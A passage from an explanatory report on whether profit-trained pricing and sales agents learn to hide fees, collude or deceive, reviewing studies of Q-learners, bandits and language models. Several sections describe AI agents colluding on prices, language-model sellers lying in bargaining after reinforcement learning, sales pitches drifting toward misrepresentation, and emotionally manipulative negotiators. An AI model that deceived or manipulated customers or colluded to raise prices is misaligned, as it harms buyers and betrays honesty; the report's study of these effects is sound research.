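Suppose some of the shop's customers resent the late charge and ask for refunds or don't come back. If these losses average L dollars per drip order, over and above any losses on all-in orders, the drip display earns 0.045 × (20 − L) per visitor. This falls below $0.80 when L is more than

$0.10 / 0.045 = $2.22.

With a loss of $3 per order, for example, the drip display is really worth about $0.77 per visitor. But a bandit whose reward is the profit recorded at checkout would still estimate its value at $0.90 and keep choosing it.

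To correct this, the designers would have to trace each refund or lost customer to the display that person saw, perhaps months earlier, and subtract the cost from that display's reward. Even this would miss some damage. If angry customers tell their friends or post reviews, fewer people will buy from either display. The estimated rewards for both displays then fall together, and the drip display keeps its lead, although the shop might earn more without it.

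Legal costs can take even longer to arrive. StubHub agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC charges that in mid-May 2025 it advertised ticket prices without mandatory fees, after a federal rule had banned the practice. The FTC filed the case eleven months after the tickets were sold. A fine can discourage a learning agent only if someone includes it in the reward.

Later losses do not always outweigh the gain from obscuring a price. In StubHub's tests, Blake and colleagues found no sign that showing fees late drove customers away. Buyers who saw the fees late were 3.3% less likely to abandon the site over the next 12 months than buyers who saw them upfront. The difference shrank to an insignificant 0.65% among people who had been logged in before the experiment. This comparison is fairer because it doesn't depend on who bought during the test. Showing fees late also raised revenue by 15%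 among users with at least ten recent visits, who had plenty of chances to learn about the fees.

A newspaper had a different experience with subscriptions. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, randomly offered 1.4 million readers trials that either renewed automatically or ended unless the reader renewed. The newspaper disclosed the terms, so this was not obfuscation, but automatic renewal also earns money from customers who fail to act. The better offer depended on what the newspaper counted and when:

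- During the trial, 35% fewer readers subscribed when the offer renewed automatically.
- For several months afterwards, subscription rates were higher with automatic renewal, by as much as 38%.
- After about a year, the ranking reversed again. Over the whole period, 23% fewer readers ever subscribed.
- Total revenue stayed about 2.5 cents per reader higher with automatic renewal, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

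A bandit algorithm rewarded for sign-ups would have chosen the trial that ended by itself, while one rewarded for subscriptions three months later would have chosen automatic renewal. A reward that counted only people who had accepted a trial would have been even more misleading, because it would have left out everyone the offer had put off. Among readers who accepted a trial, the share who then paid for at least a month was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal.

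Companies that run their own experiments have the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers the views of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, which is too short to measure the long-term results platforms care about. The experts agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually point in the same direction. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the exceptions they named include some pricing tests and "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away. Hidden fees are more like these exceptions than like a routine design change, so short tests are less reliable for them than for most changes.

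### What rivals change

The shop can find drip pricing without other sellers' cooperation. It earns the extra ten cents per visitor from its own customers when they order, whereas price fixing works only if rivals also keep their prices high.

Rivals still affect what the shop learns, because one seller's disclosure can inform every seller's customers. Suppose a competitor switches to all-in prices and runs advertisements warning about checkout fees. The shop's visitors now expect the fee, and its drip display converts only 3.8% of them, while the all-in display still converts 4.0%. A learner that averages its whole history will be slow to switch to the all-in display. If it has already shown the drip display to 100,000 visitors at 4.5%, that display's average will stay above 4.0% for another 250,000 visitors. A learner that gives more weight to recent results would adapt faster, but its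 estimates would be noisier.

If the rivals are learning too, each one's exploration changes the others' results, so the outcome depends on how much they explore as well as on where they start. In Normann and Wenzel's laboratory game, shrouding earned an extra 10 per unit only if everyone did it, and disclosing earned 5. Suppose four bandits played this game, ignoring base prices. If they begin by choosing at random, a bandit's three rivals all shroud in one round out of eight. Shrouding then earns 1.25 per unit on average and disclosing earns 5, so all four should learn to disclose. But if they begin by shrouding and each tries disclosure in fewer than about 21% of rounds, shrouding earns more and they should stay with it.

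When rivals disclose their fees, buyers do not always learn from it, and hiding fees can even become more profitable. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that StubHub stopped showing all-in prices in 2015 because competitors' prices looked lower without their fees. The complaint also quotes an internal StubHub document that attributes an initial rise in the company's results to the few days in May 2025 when competitors had switched to all-in prices and StubHub had not. The document explains that "Lowest lead-in price wins." Buyers had little time to learn in those few days, but a bandit algorithm would have registered the same initial gain.

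Part of the gain seems to come from people who would otherwise not buy at all. StubHub's chief executive, Eric Baker, told CNBC that conversions had dropped by about 10% in states such as New York that already required all-in prices (Newsio, *StubHub CEO says recent change to all-in ticket prices will dent revenue*, 2025). Buyers there could not switch to a competitor with a lower-looking price, because the law applied to competitors too. The drop is also close to the 11% fall that would reverse the 12.4% increase in purchases from the 2015 experiment.

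## What do the experiments on algorithmic collusion show, and how far do they carry over?

The best-known evidence that profit-seeking software can harm buyers without being told to concerns how high prices are, not how clear they are. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to set prices above the competitive level and punished each other for undercutting. Nobody had instructed them to do either, and they could not communicate.

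### The market and the learners

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every period both set a price at the same moment, and the share of buyers who choose firm 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The final 1 represents the option of buying from neither firm. As a firm lowers its price, it gradually gains buyers, some from its rival and some who would otherwise have bought nothing. Firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

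*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives two benchmarks for this market. In the competitive outcome, each firm charges the price that is best for it given the other's price, which is about 1.47, and earns 0.223. If the firms maximise their joint profit, as a monopolist who owned both would, each charges about 1.93 and earns 0.338.

The learners choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each remembers only the two prices from the period before, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. With 15 prices to value in each situation, a learner keeps 3,375 estimates and updates one per period:

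new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

In the main version, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the weight on future profits, δ, is 0.95. Because future profits count, a price cut loses value if the rival's reaction to it leads to poor profits.

At first the learners choose prices at random. They do so less often over time, but about two-thirds of their choices are still random after 100,000 periods. A session ends when neither learner's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market.

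### High prices, and punishment for cutting them

Their measure of collusion is the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. In the main version it was 85%, so each firm earned about 0.320, or 44% more than under competition. When the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration, it stayed between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

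High prices alone could mean that the learners had not learned that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the learners' strategies had settled, forced one learner to cut its price for a single period, and then let both return to their learned strategies. If both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 according to the demand formula, and a firm that cuts its price to 1.62 earns 0.355 for one period. In the next period, the rival cuts its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and the first firm charges about the same, so each earns only 0.25. Prices usually climb back within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable overall. After a small cut, both firms went on to charge even less than the cut price, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to their earlier level.

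The learners priced close to the competitive level when punishment could not work. Without memory of past prices, they earned only slightly more than competitive firms. When the discount factor δ was 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the profit gain was 16%. The gaps between the 15 available prices could account for most of that gain.

Calvano and colleagues gave their learning algorithms a list of numbers to choose from, along with last period's prices and a profit figure. No option was labelled "punish". The algorithms learned a strategy of retaliation and forgiveness from reward alone, so this is a much clearer case of discovery than any experiment with a language model could be.

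However, what the algorithms learned was specific to their partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired each learner with a new rival, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

People also collude tacitly, so *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) tested Q-learners and human participants in the same simpler market. With two firms, markets run entirely by algorithms were always more collusive than markets that included humans. With three firms, markets with one algorithm and two humans were more competitive than all-human markets.

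### What the critics dispute

With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' learners needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if firms changed their prices every five minutes. The learners begin to raise prices well before that, and a firm could train its software in a simulation first, though the drop after re-pairing suggests that such training would only partly carry over. The long wait also fits poorly with the learners' goal, because with δ at 0.95, profit 100 periods ahead counts for 0.6% as much as profit today. A firm with these preferences would care very little about what it earned after 850,000 periods, but the profit gain leaves out everything the firms earn before then.

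Den Boer and colleagues reduced the market to two possible prices so that they could work out every strategy. They found that the learners did not systematically learn to collude, and that many of the high prices came from strategies with no reward or punishment. Changing the algorithm's settings did not solve the problem. They also showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern of prices after a forced cut. They think firms would have little reason to adopt this algorithm, since a simple, reasonable alternative can outperform it.

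How the learner updates its estimates also matters. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022), two firms sell identical products that cost $2 each to make, and buyers will pay up to $10. Suppose firm A charges $7 and firm B charges $8. Firm A makes the sale and earns $5. A standard Q-learner in A's position updates only its estimate for $7. A learner that also calculates what other prices would have earned finds that $7.90 would have brought in $5.90 and $8.10 nothing. The same calculation shows that firm B, which earned nothing, should have charged a little less than $7.

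When the learners maximized only current profit, those that considered the alternatives soon brought prices down almost to $2, while the others settled far above cost. A learner that didn't consider the alternatives might try $6 when its rival charges $5, earn nothing, and record $6 as a bad price. Later, when the rival charges $8, a price of $6 would win every buyer, but the learner no longer tries it. More random exploration lowered prices only a little, and telling the learners that a lower price never reduces demand lowered them far more.

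When the learners valued future profits, even those that considered alternatives charged more than the competitive price, though significantly less than those that did not. Asker and colleagues attribute the higher prices partly to the threat of punishment. But prices also stayed high when the learners could not react to past prices, so punishment cannot be the full explanation.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, reach a similar conclusion for sellers who estimate demand while ignoring their rivals' prices. If these sellers explore too little, prices can settle almost anywhere between competitive and collusive levels. If they keep exploring, prices become competitive. A seller who tracks rivals' prices earns more than one who doesn't, so firms have a reason to start tracking them.

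Buyers pay too much whether sellers punish undercutting or fail to learn that it is profitable, but the difference matters for obfuscation. A seller that never discovers the benefit of undercutting has the same problem as a bandit algorithm that stops using a drip-pricing display after a few visitors happen not to buy. In these experiments, getting stuck tends to leave prices too high. An algorithm choosing between displays could get stuck on either one, so poor learning might just as easily keep its fees visible.

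### Petrol stations in Germany

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available. A station might adopt the software because its local market is changing, which could affect its margins anyway, so they used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station.

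Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 working paper that margins rose only at stations with local competitors and, where there were two stations, only if both adopted the software. Asker and colleagues cite an increase of up to 38% from that early work. The pattern suggests weaker competition rather than better forecasts of demand, which should also have helped stations without competitors and stations whose only competitor had no software.

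The evidence on fuel margins does not show that the software learned to collude by itself, because the algorithms are proprietary and, as Werner notes, researchers cannot observe them. There is also no sign of obfuscation, since drivers paid the higher margins as part of the price per litre.

### Language models told to maximise profit

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for each firm in Calvano and colleagues' market. The prompt omitted the demand function and the fact that the rival was a computer. It included the last 100 periods of results, the model's own notes and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, whereas Q-learners need hundreds of thousands.

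The size of the increase depended on harmless-looking wording in the prompt. One version told the model to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". The other suggested riskier experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both told the model to pursue profit, and neither suggested cooperating with a rival. The first version produced higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level, while the second led to an average price of 1.69.

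Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' written plans. Few sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of the 239 that did were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the experiment, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The next price was 0.039 higher on average. Inserting sentences about undercutting instead lowered it by 0.038.

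GPT-4's training data very probably included material on price wars, so the model did not necessarily discover the behaviour itself. Fish and colleagues suggest that published research and court cases on collusion may influence such models. The models also responded differently from Q-learners when the researchers tried to make them less patient. A version of the second prompt that said earlier profit is always preferable left the average price at 1.69, and the models wrote about price wars more often.

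High prices persisted with newer models. GPT-5.2, given the first prompt in February 2026, charged 1.79 on average. But *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which used each provider's cheapest model and four firms per market, found that results varied by model. Claude captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT gained nothing because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level. None of these models could send messages. Fish and colleagues note that models in a simulation by the company Andon Labs had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

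### Checking whether anyone punishes a price cut

Tran and Yu test directly for punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (October 2026). They copy a running market, including the agents' notes and the random numbers that will determine their next answers. In the copy, they force one firm to cut its price for a period. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, which is a response of 1. Even a firm that cares only about its current profit would have a response of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. To count as enforcement, the response must be larger than this, and the cut must not be profitable for the firm that made it.

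Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners passed the test, with a response of 1.3. Of nine prompted language models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 passed. It fully matched a 10% price cut, but reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated.

One of Fish and colleagues' arguments is that a model's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, which is consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu weakened this argument by finding the same correlation in a model that they had told to consider only current profit, and which therefore had no reason to punish anyone.

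They also trained small language models using reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward. Before training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival. What it learned depended on the rival it trained against.

| Rival during training | What the model learned | Profit against its own copy, compared with competition | Response to a 10% price cut |
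|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Charge cost plus half a unit | 1.05 times | None |
| One that copies the model's last price | Keep the price at about twice cost | 1.50 times | None |
| One that often undercuts | Copy the rival's last price | 1.49 times | Matches it in full |

The table shows the first training run of each kind. The last two models earn almost the same profit and usually charge the same price, but only the third enforces that price by punishing a firm that undercuts it. The second has learned to avoid punishment but does not punish others, so a firm would gain by undercutting it. Even the third kind of training produced enforcement in only four of nine runs, and price cuts of 5% or less were still profitable.

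Responding with a price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting and earned more than matching its cuts. The models never learned to do this because they hardly ever tried it. Each run produced only 5 to 23 price wars in about 40,000 responses to a cut. When Tran and Yu inserted a price war into one response in ten and trained the model as if it had chosen that response itself, every run learned the tactic. Q-learners, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

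A language model's initial habits limit what it can discover when it is trained on profit. To start a price war, the model had to produce a number that appeared nowhere in the prompt. A "service fee" added late in a purchase is familiar from commercial writing, so a model that writes its own listings may try one far more often, which would give training something to reinforce.

### When sellers also bid for advertising

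The agents in all these experiments could change only their prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) had two Q-learning sellers on a marketplace like Amazon set prices and also bid for the sponsored position at the top of the search results. Some shoppers look only at the first result or two because they find searching takes too much effort.

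If the sellers compete without learning algorithms, high search costs make the top position more valuable, so they bid more for it and pass the expense on to buyers. The Q-learners instead coordinated on low bids, because advertising mostly moved customers from one seller to the other and both gained by paying less for it. When search costs were high, the saving on advertising outweighed the tendency towards higher prices, and prices fell below the competitive level. Lower prices also attracted more buyers to the marketplace, so the platform could gain enough in commission to make up for the lost advertising revenue.

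Data from more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon fit this prediction. Prices were lower where high search costs coincided with heavy use of pricing algorithms. But Zhao and Berman had to infer search costs from product rankings and sales, and algorithm use from how sellers' prices moved together, so this evidence is less direct than the simulation.

Their result is a reason not to predict what learners will do with fees from what they do with prices, since one additional choice reversed the effect on buyers. It doesn't suggest that a fee setting would help buyers too. The sellers in the model saved money at the expense of the platform's advertising revenue, and they could not make searching harder, as a seller can by hiding a fee.

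### Why neither problem implies the other

When both firms in Calvano and colleagues' market charge 1.78, either can earn 10% more for one period by cutting its price. The high price therefore lasts only if the rival would respond to a cut or if neither firm has noticed the opportunity. Drip pricing, as in the online shop, doesn't depend on rivals holding back in this way.

The conditions that prevent collusion may therefore do nothing to prevent obfuscation. Calvano and colleagues' learners priced almost competitively when they ignored the future, but a short-sighted bandit can still learn to hide a fee, and is more likely to do so if the refunds and lost customers come later. Additional competitors made the Q-learners less collusive, but in Carlin's model they make complicated prices more common. A Q-learner also had to relearn cooperation with each new rival, while a display that misleads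 shoppers should often keep working when a competitor is replaced. Some remedies for collusion could even encourage obfuscation. According to research that Zhao and Berman describe, a platform can disrupt collusion by steering shoppers towards cheaper sellers, but if it ranks sellers by the first price shown, it rewards those that move part of the price into a late fee.

Successful collusion does not show that the same agents would obscure their prices. The simulated buyers in Calvano and colleagues' market see every price in full and respond to it, so the agents could not have profited from obfuscation even if they had been able to try it.

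Collusion and the obscuring of prices and terms overlap when one honest seller can spoil the profit for everyone, as in Normann and Wenzel's laboratory game. The results on collusion are more relevant in such cases, including the finding that collusion weakens as the number of firms grows.

Tran and Yu's method could separate the two cases. A researcher could make two copies of a market in which every seller hides a fee, and force the same seller in each to show its all-in price. The rivals would carry on as before in one copy and be free to respond in the other. If the seller loses money even when its rivals don't respond, hiding the fee is profitable because buyers overlook it. If it loses money only when they respond, the rivals are enforcing the practice.

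## What happens when agents are trained on sales or profit?

In most of the collusion experiments, the learners could change only their prices. In Affonso's simulated marketplace, prices are fixed and six sellers learn how to present their products. Their customer is an AI shopping assistant, which Affonso represents with a formula.

### A shopper with measured biases

The assistant gives each product the score

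U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias,

and its chance of choosing a product is proportional to e^U. Several things raise the bias term:

- A place in the top three adds 0.90, and first place adds another 0.40. Last place adds 0.15.
- A badge such as "Top Pick" adds 1.20.
- Each of three levels of manipulation adds up to 0.50, with a larger effect in prominent positions.
- A decoy, an inferior offer that makes another product look good, adds 0.40.

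Affonso based these numbers on tests of real language models and, for badges and decoys, partly on studies of people. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time.

In the simulation, bias easily outweighs quality and price. Before bias, the best product (quality 0.90, price 0.49) scores −0.012 and the worst (quality 0.20, price 0.32) scores −0.066, so the assistant is only about 6% more likely to choose the best product than the worst. Moving a product from fourth place to first adds 1.30 to its score, which makes the assistant 3.7 times as likely to choose it. The choice between the best and worst products matters much more to the buyer, whose consumer surplus (quality minus price) is 0.41 with the best and −0.12 with the worst.

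The platform ranks products by (1 − w) × quality + w × bid/2, where w is the weight on payment. It sets w to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, chooses which product gets the badge, and decides whether to show a decoy. It earns a share of the winning seller's bid. Affonso ran the market 100 times under each of four conditions, using Q-learning for whichever side could learn.

| Condition | Consumer surplus | Change |
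|---|---|---|
| Platform ranks by quality, sellers neither manipulate nor bid | 0.303 | – |
| Only the sellers learn | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Only the platform learns | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both learn | 0.191 | −37.1% |

### Why ranking by payment decides the outcome

Buyers gain when only the sellers learn to manipulate. This may be because manipulation works better in prominent positions. At the highest level, it adds 1.50 to the score of the product in first place and only 0.77 to one in the middle of the list. If the platform ranks by quality and gives the best product the badge, that product wins 61% of purchases when no sellers manipulate and 71% when they all manipulate as much as possible. Consumer surplus then works out at 0.336, close to the 0.333 in the simulation. This explanation is simpler than Affonso's, which is that better sellers have larger margins and can spend more on polishing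 their descriptions. Manipulation costs nothing in the model's profit formula.

When a platform ranks products by payment, a poor product can appear first, where manipulation helps it most. The worst seller's share of purchases rose from 5.5% when the platform ranked by quality to 18.6% when it gave weight to bids.

Affonso also fixed w, the weight on payment, and let only the sellers learn. Their learning raised consumer surplus by 7% to 9% when w was between 0 and 0.67, but lowered it by 69% when w was 1. The change is probably so abrupt because any remaining weight on quality ranks sellers who bid the same amount by quality. At w = 1 those sellers tie, so a poor product may come first without outbidding anyone, depending on how the program breaks ties.

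The platform's own learning is harder to interpret. Affonso adds the separate effects of the platform and the sellers (27.0% − 9.6% = 17.4%) and concludes that learning together more than doubles the harm. But when only the platform learns, the sellers always bid zero. If the platform earns only from winning bids, it earned nothing under any setting and had no reason to prefer one. The 27.0% loss would then come from arbitrary choices rather than from learning to exploit anyone.

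When both sides learned, the platform earned an average of 0.027 per round, which implies an average winning bid of about 0.18 out of a maximum of 2, so sellers paid little for their positions. Buyers' losses may have come more from the platform no longer ranking by quality than from bad sellers buying top positions.

Further tests suggest that the sellers' manipulation was not the main cause of the harm. Joint learning cut consumer surplus by 29.4% when the assistant had only its position bias, but raised it by 10.3% when the assistant's only bias was susceptibility to manipulation. With every bias except susceptibility to manipulation, the loss was 38.7%, slightly more than in the full model. An assistant with no biases left buyers no worse off. When buyers overruled the assistant half the time and chose the best product themselves, consumer surplus still fell by 15.1%.

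The results held with simpler learners that do not track market conditions. Two types of bandit algorithm caused losses of 28% and 30%. This fits the earlier argument that exploiting a buyer's mistakes does not require the memory and punishment that sustain high prices.

Affonso's sellers had very little to discover, however. They chose among four levels of manipulation, labeled from "honest" to "maximum", and the designers made each step up raise the product's score at no cost to the seller. The highest level was therefore always best, whatever the other sellers did, yet some sellers had not reached it after 100,000 rounds. The simulation shows that a learner can learn that manipulation pays when it is offered as a setting, but not that it could devise a misleading description. The assistant also saw every price in full, so no seller could hide one.

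### The shrouding game remains untested

There seems to be no published experiment in which reinforcement learners choose whether to hide or disclose an add-on price. Despite its title, *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) lets its Q-learners choose only among 11 prices from 0 to 5. Zhao and Berman's sellers have no fee to hide.

Normann and Wenzel's laboratory game would be easy to run with learning programs, but the outcome with two sellers is hard to predict. If both sellers start by choosing at random, shrouding and disclosing earn the same on average (ignoring base prices), so a few lucky early rounds could decide which practice they settle on.

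### Language models trained on customers' choices

Language models can write their own sales pitches, so training them on sales leaves more room for unexpected tactics. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on descriptions of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon and tested them on another 1,024. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, each with a short biography. One version of each model learned from winning pitches alone, and another also learned from the customers' comments.

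El and Zou measured deception by giving GPT-4o each product description and the pitch written from it, and asking whether the pitch misrepresented the product. They repeated the experiment with customers defined by traits such as age, education and income rather than by biographies. In the table, 50% would mean a tie between the trained and untrained models.

| Customers described by | Model | Trained on | Choices won by the trained model | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
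|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Biography | Qwen | Pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Biography | Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Biography | Llama | Pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Demographic traits | Qwen | Winning pitches | 54.0% | 1.17% → 1.27% |
| Demographic traits | Qwen | Pitches and comments | 57.8% | 1.17% → 1.24% |
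| Demographic traits | Llama | Winning pitches | 58.8% | 2.44% → 2.70% |
| Demographic traits | Llama | Pitches and comments | 57.1% | 2.44% → 3.58% |

El and Zou summarise the sales results as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. One version gained 6.3 points in sales and produced 5.7% more misrepresentation, while the other gained 5.9 points and produced 14.0% more. The 6.3-point gain means that simulated customers who had to pick one of two pitches chose the trained model's 56.3% of the time, not that more products were sold.

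The 14.0% is a relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more flagged pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the judge three times. For this version of Llama, their percentages correspond to 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches out of 1,024 before training and 28, 26 and 26 afterwards, so the whole increase comes from one run.

Other results are more convincing. Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The comparisons are not independent, however, because they share two base models. The largest increase was for Llama with demographic customers and training on comments, where the judge flagged an average of 25 pitches before training and 37 afterwards, with a clear increase in each of the three runs.

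It is less clear that misrepresentation won customers. When customers were described by biographies, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% after it trained on winning pitches, but customers liked its new pitches no better than the old ones. Some of the increase may therefore come from retraining a model on its own writing, regardless of which pitches the researchers keep. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate this effect from the effect of selecting winning pitches.

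The simulated customers were also unusually easy to deceive. They saw two pitches but not the product description, and they never received the product. So a customer told that a watch case was made of silicone could not find out that it wasn't, leave a bad review or ask for a refund. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented details.

In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But these participants also only read pitches, and the test did not examine whether invented details attracted them.

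The judge, GPT-4o, may also have mislabeled some pitches. It agreed with human labels on 18 of 20, including all ten that the human rater considered honest. But ten is too few to rule out that it wrongly flags, say, 1% of honest pitches, an error rate about as high as the lowest rates in the table. These false alarms would probably affect the trained and untrained models alike, so they cast more doubt on the size of the increase than on its direction.

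These results show that a model free to write anything can drift slightly towards false claims when it is trained on customers' choices. None of them concern prices. A model that wrote the price section of a listing might similarly drift towards leaving out fees, but that would depend on whether customers noticed.

### Bargaining for a share of the profit

A negotiating seller can also profit by misleading the buyer about the lowest price it would accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained language models to bargain for profit. Their main experiments involve cheap household goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna rather than cars.

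Suppose a seller would accept anything above $1.00 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2.00. In each round, both make an offer and send a message at the same time. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. If they never reach a deal, both earn nothing. If they trade at $1.70, the seller captures 70% of the $1.00 between their limits, and this share was the reward in training. The prompt gave the model its role, the product and its own limit, and told it to describe its strategy privately before writing to the other side. The prompt did not mention honesty, and the reward did not depend on what the messages said.

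The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a seller against an untrained copy acting as the buyer. They gave the seller the buyer's limit, but gave the buyer only a range containing the seller's limit. GPT-5.2 rated the seller's honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means withholding information without lying, 1 means making misleading but technically true claims, and 0 means outright lies. Untrained models scored about 2. The table shows what changed after training with two common reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and CISPO.

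| Change after training the seller | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, as a share of the gap between the limits | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Honesty score | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Share of negotiations that ended in a deal | −13 points | −28 points |

With CISPO, the average price was slightly above the most the buyer should have been willing to pay, so buyers lost money on average. In the rice example, that price would be about $2.03. Prices were also higher and honesty lower for more expensive products, up to $10,000.

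Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested what the messages contributed by letting the models exchange only offers. The CISPO seller's prices stayed just as high, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 76% to 30%. So its aggressive offers raised the price, while the messages helped get the buyer to accept. Those messages were not necessarily elaborate lies. In one example from a model trained to play both roles, the messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training, but the offers went past the other side's limit.

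Training the model as a buyer lowered the price by about 0.45 of the gap and the buyer's honesty score by about 0.35. The role of the messages is uncertain here too. Without them, the CISPO buyer's average price rose from 0.22 below the midpoint to almost exactly the midpoint, so its messages had apparently helped it get a lower price. The GRPO buyer paid the same price with or without messages, although its honesty score had fallen just as much.

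The honesty scores are better for comparing models than for measuring how dishonest each one is. A second judge, GLM 5.2, rated the same negotiations and ranked the 16 experiments in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. But when one of the researchers scored 20 dialogues by hand, only 27% of GPT-5.2's ratings matched exactly. The automatic judges had disagreed on most of these dialogues, so a poor match was likely.

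Bargaining of this kind differs from obfuscation because the buyer sees every offer and pays the agreed price. The seller conceals the lowest price it would accept, which few shops disclose. Some of the dishonesty was also present before training. Five other language models that had none of this training made misleading claims about their limits in the same game. Reward strengthened a tendency already common in such models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues see this as an extension of a 2023 study by Pan and colleagues, which found that language agents optimised for a numerical reward behaved less ethically on a benchmark called Machiavelli.

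### Evolving an emotional strategy

A developer can also improve an agent by selection, without changing the language model's weights. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that haggle over second-hand goods, vehicles and rented housing. It evolves policies, each of which is a set of probabilities for moving between seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness and happiness. Before each of the buyer's turns, the program picks an emotion using these probabilities and adds a line such as "You feel [angry]" to the prompt. It tests 20 policies in negotiations, favours those that obtain low prices quickly, then mixes and randomly alters them to make the next generation.

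Buyers' savings rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 90% to 100%. Savings were about the same after ten generations, at 40.1%. But the policies faced the same opponents in training and testing, so they might do worse against an unfamiliar seller.

Selection acted only on the emotions, and the language model wrote the words. In one published transcript, a buyer hoping to pay $108 for a $120 chandelier tearfully tells the seller that it would have to skip meals to pay $85. It ends up paying $100. Another buyer mentions medical bills while haggling over a car. A model told to sound sad can invent such claims by drawing on many human stories of hardship.

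Long and colleagues also report that sellers learned manipulative tactics through this process. One threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and others made false claims about a product's condition or demand. But only the buyers evolved. The sellers were ordinary language models with fixed instructions and no emotional prompts, so they cannot have learned anything directly from selection. The paper gives examples of these tactics but no counts, so it is unclear whether sellers used them more often against evolved buyers.

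Long and colleagues themselves offer a more plausible explanation. They argue that language models have already learned manipulation from the many sales phrases in their training data, such as "limited time offer", so optimisation only has to find what triggers it. In these negotiations, an ordinary request to sell at a good price may have been enough.

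## When language-model sellers control the fees, do they hide them?

Language models in Huang and Xiao's simulated car rental market set the fees, decide where to print them and can make them harder to avoid, whereas the models trained to bargain or write sales pitches had no fees to hide.

### The contract

Six sellers offer cars for about $70 a day, although each rented day costs them $80. They make up the difference with two charges in the long rental agreement:

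- A refuelling charge of up to $15 applies if the tank comes back less than seven-eighths full. Renters can avoid it only by spending a free hour at the pump.
- The pre-ticked add-on bundle costs up to $12. Cancelling it online before the deadline takes two minutes, and an AI assistant can do this for the renter.

The renters are language models too. Each has a day of errands to run by car, worth about $8 apiece, and its instructions don't mention fees or deadlines. In tests before the market opened, these renters cancelled the bundle in time on only 36% of rentals, and refuelled on 72% of the days when they needed to. If both charges are at their maximum and the tank always needs filling, the average renter pays

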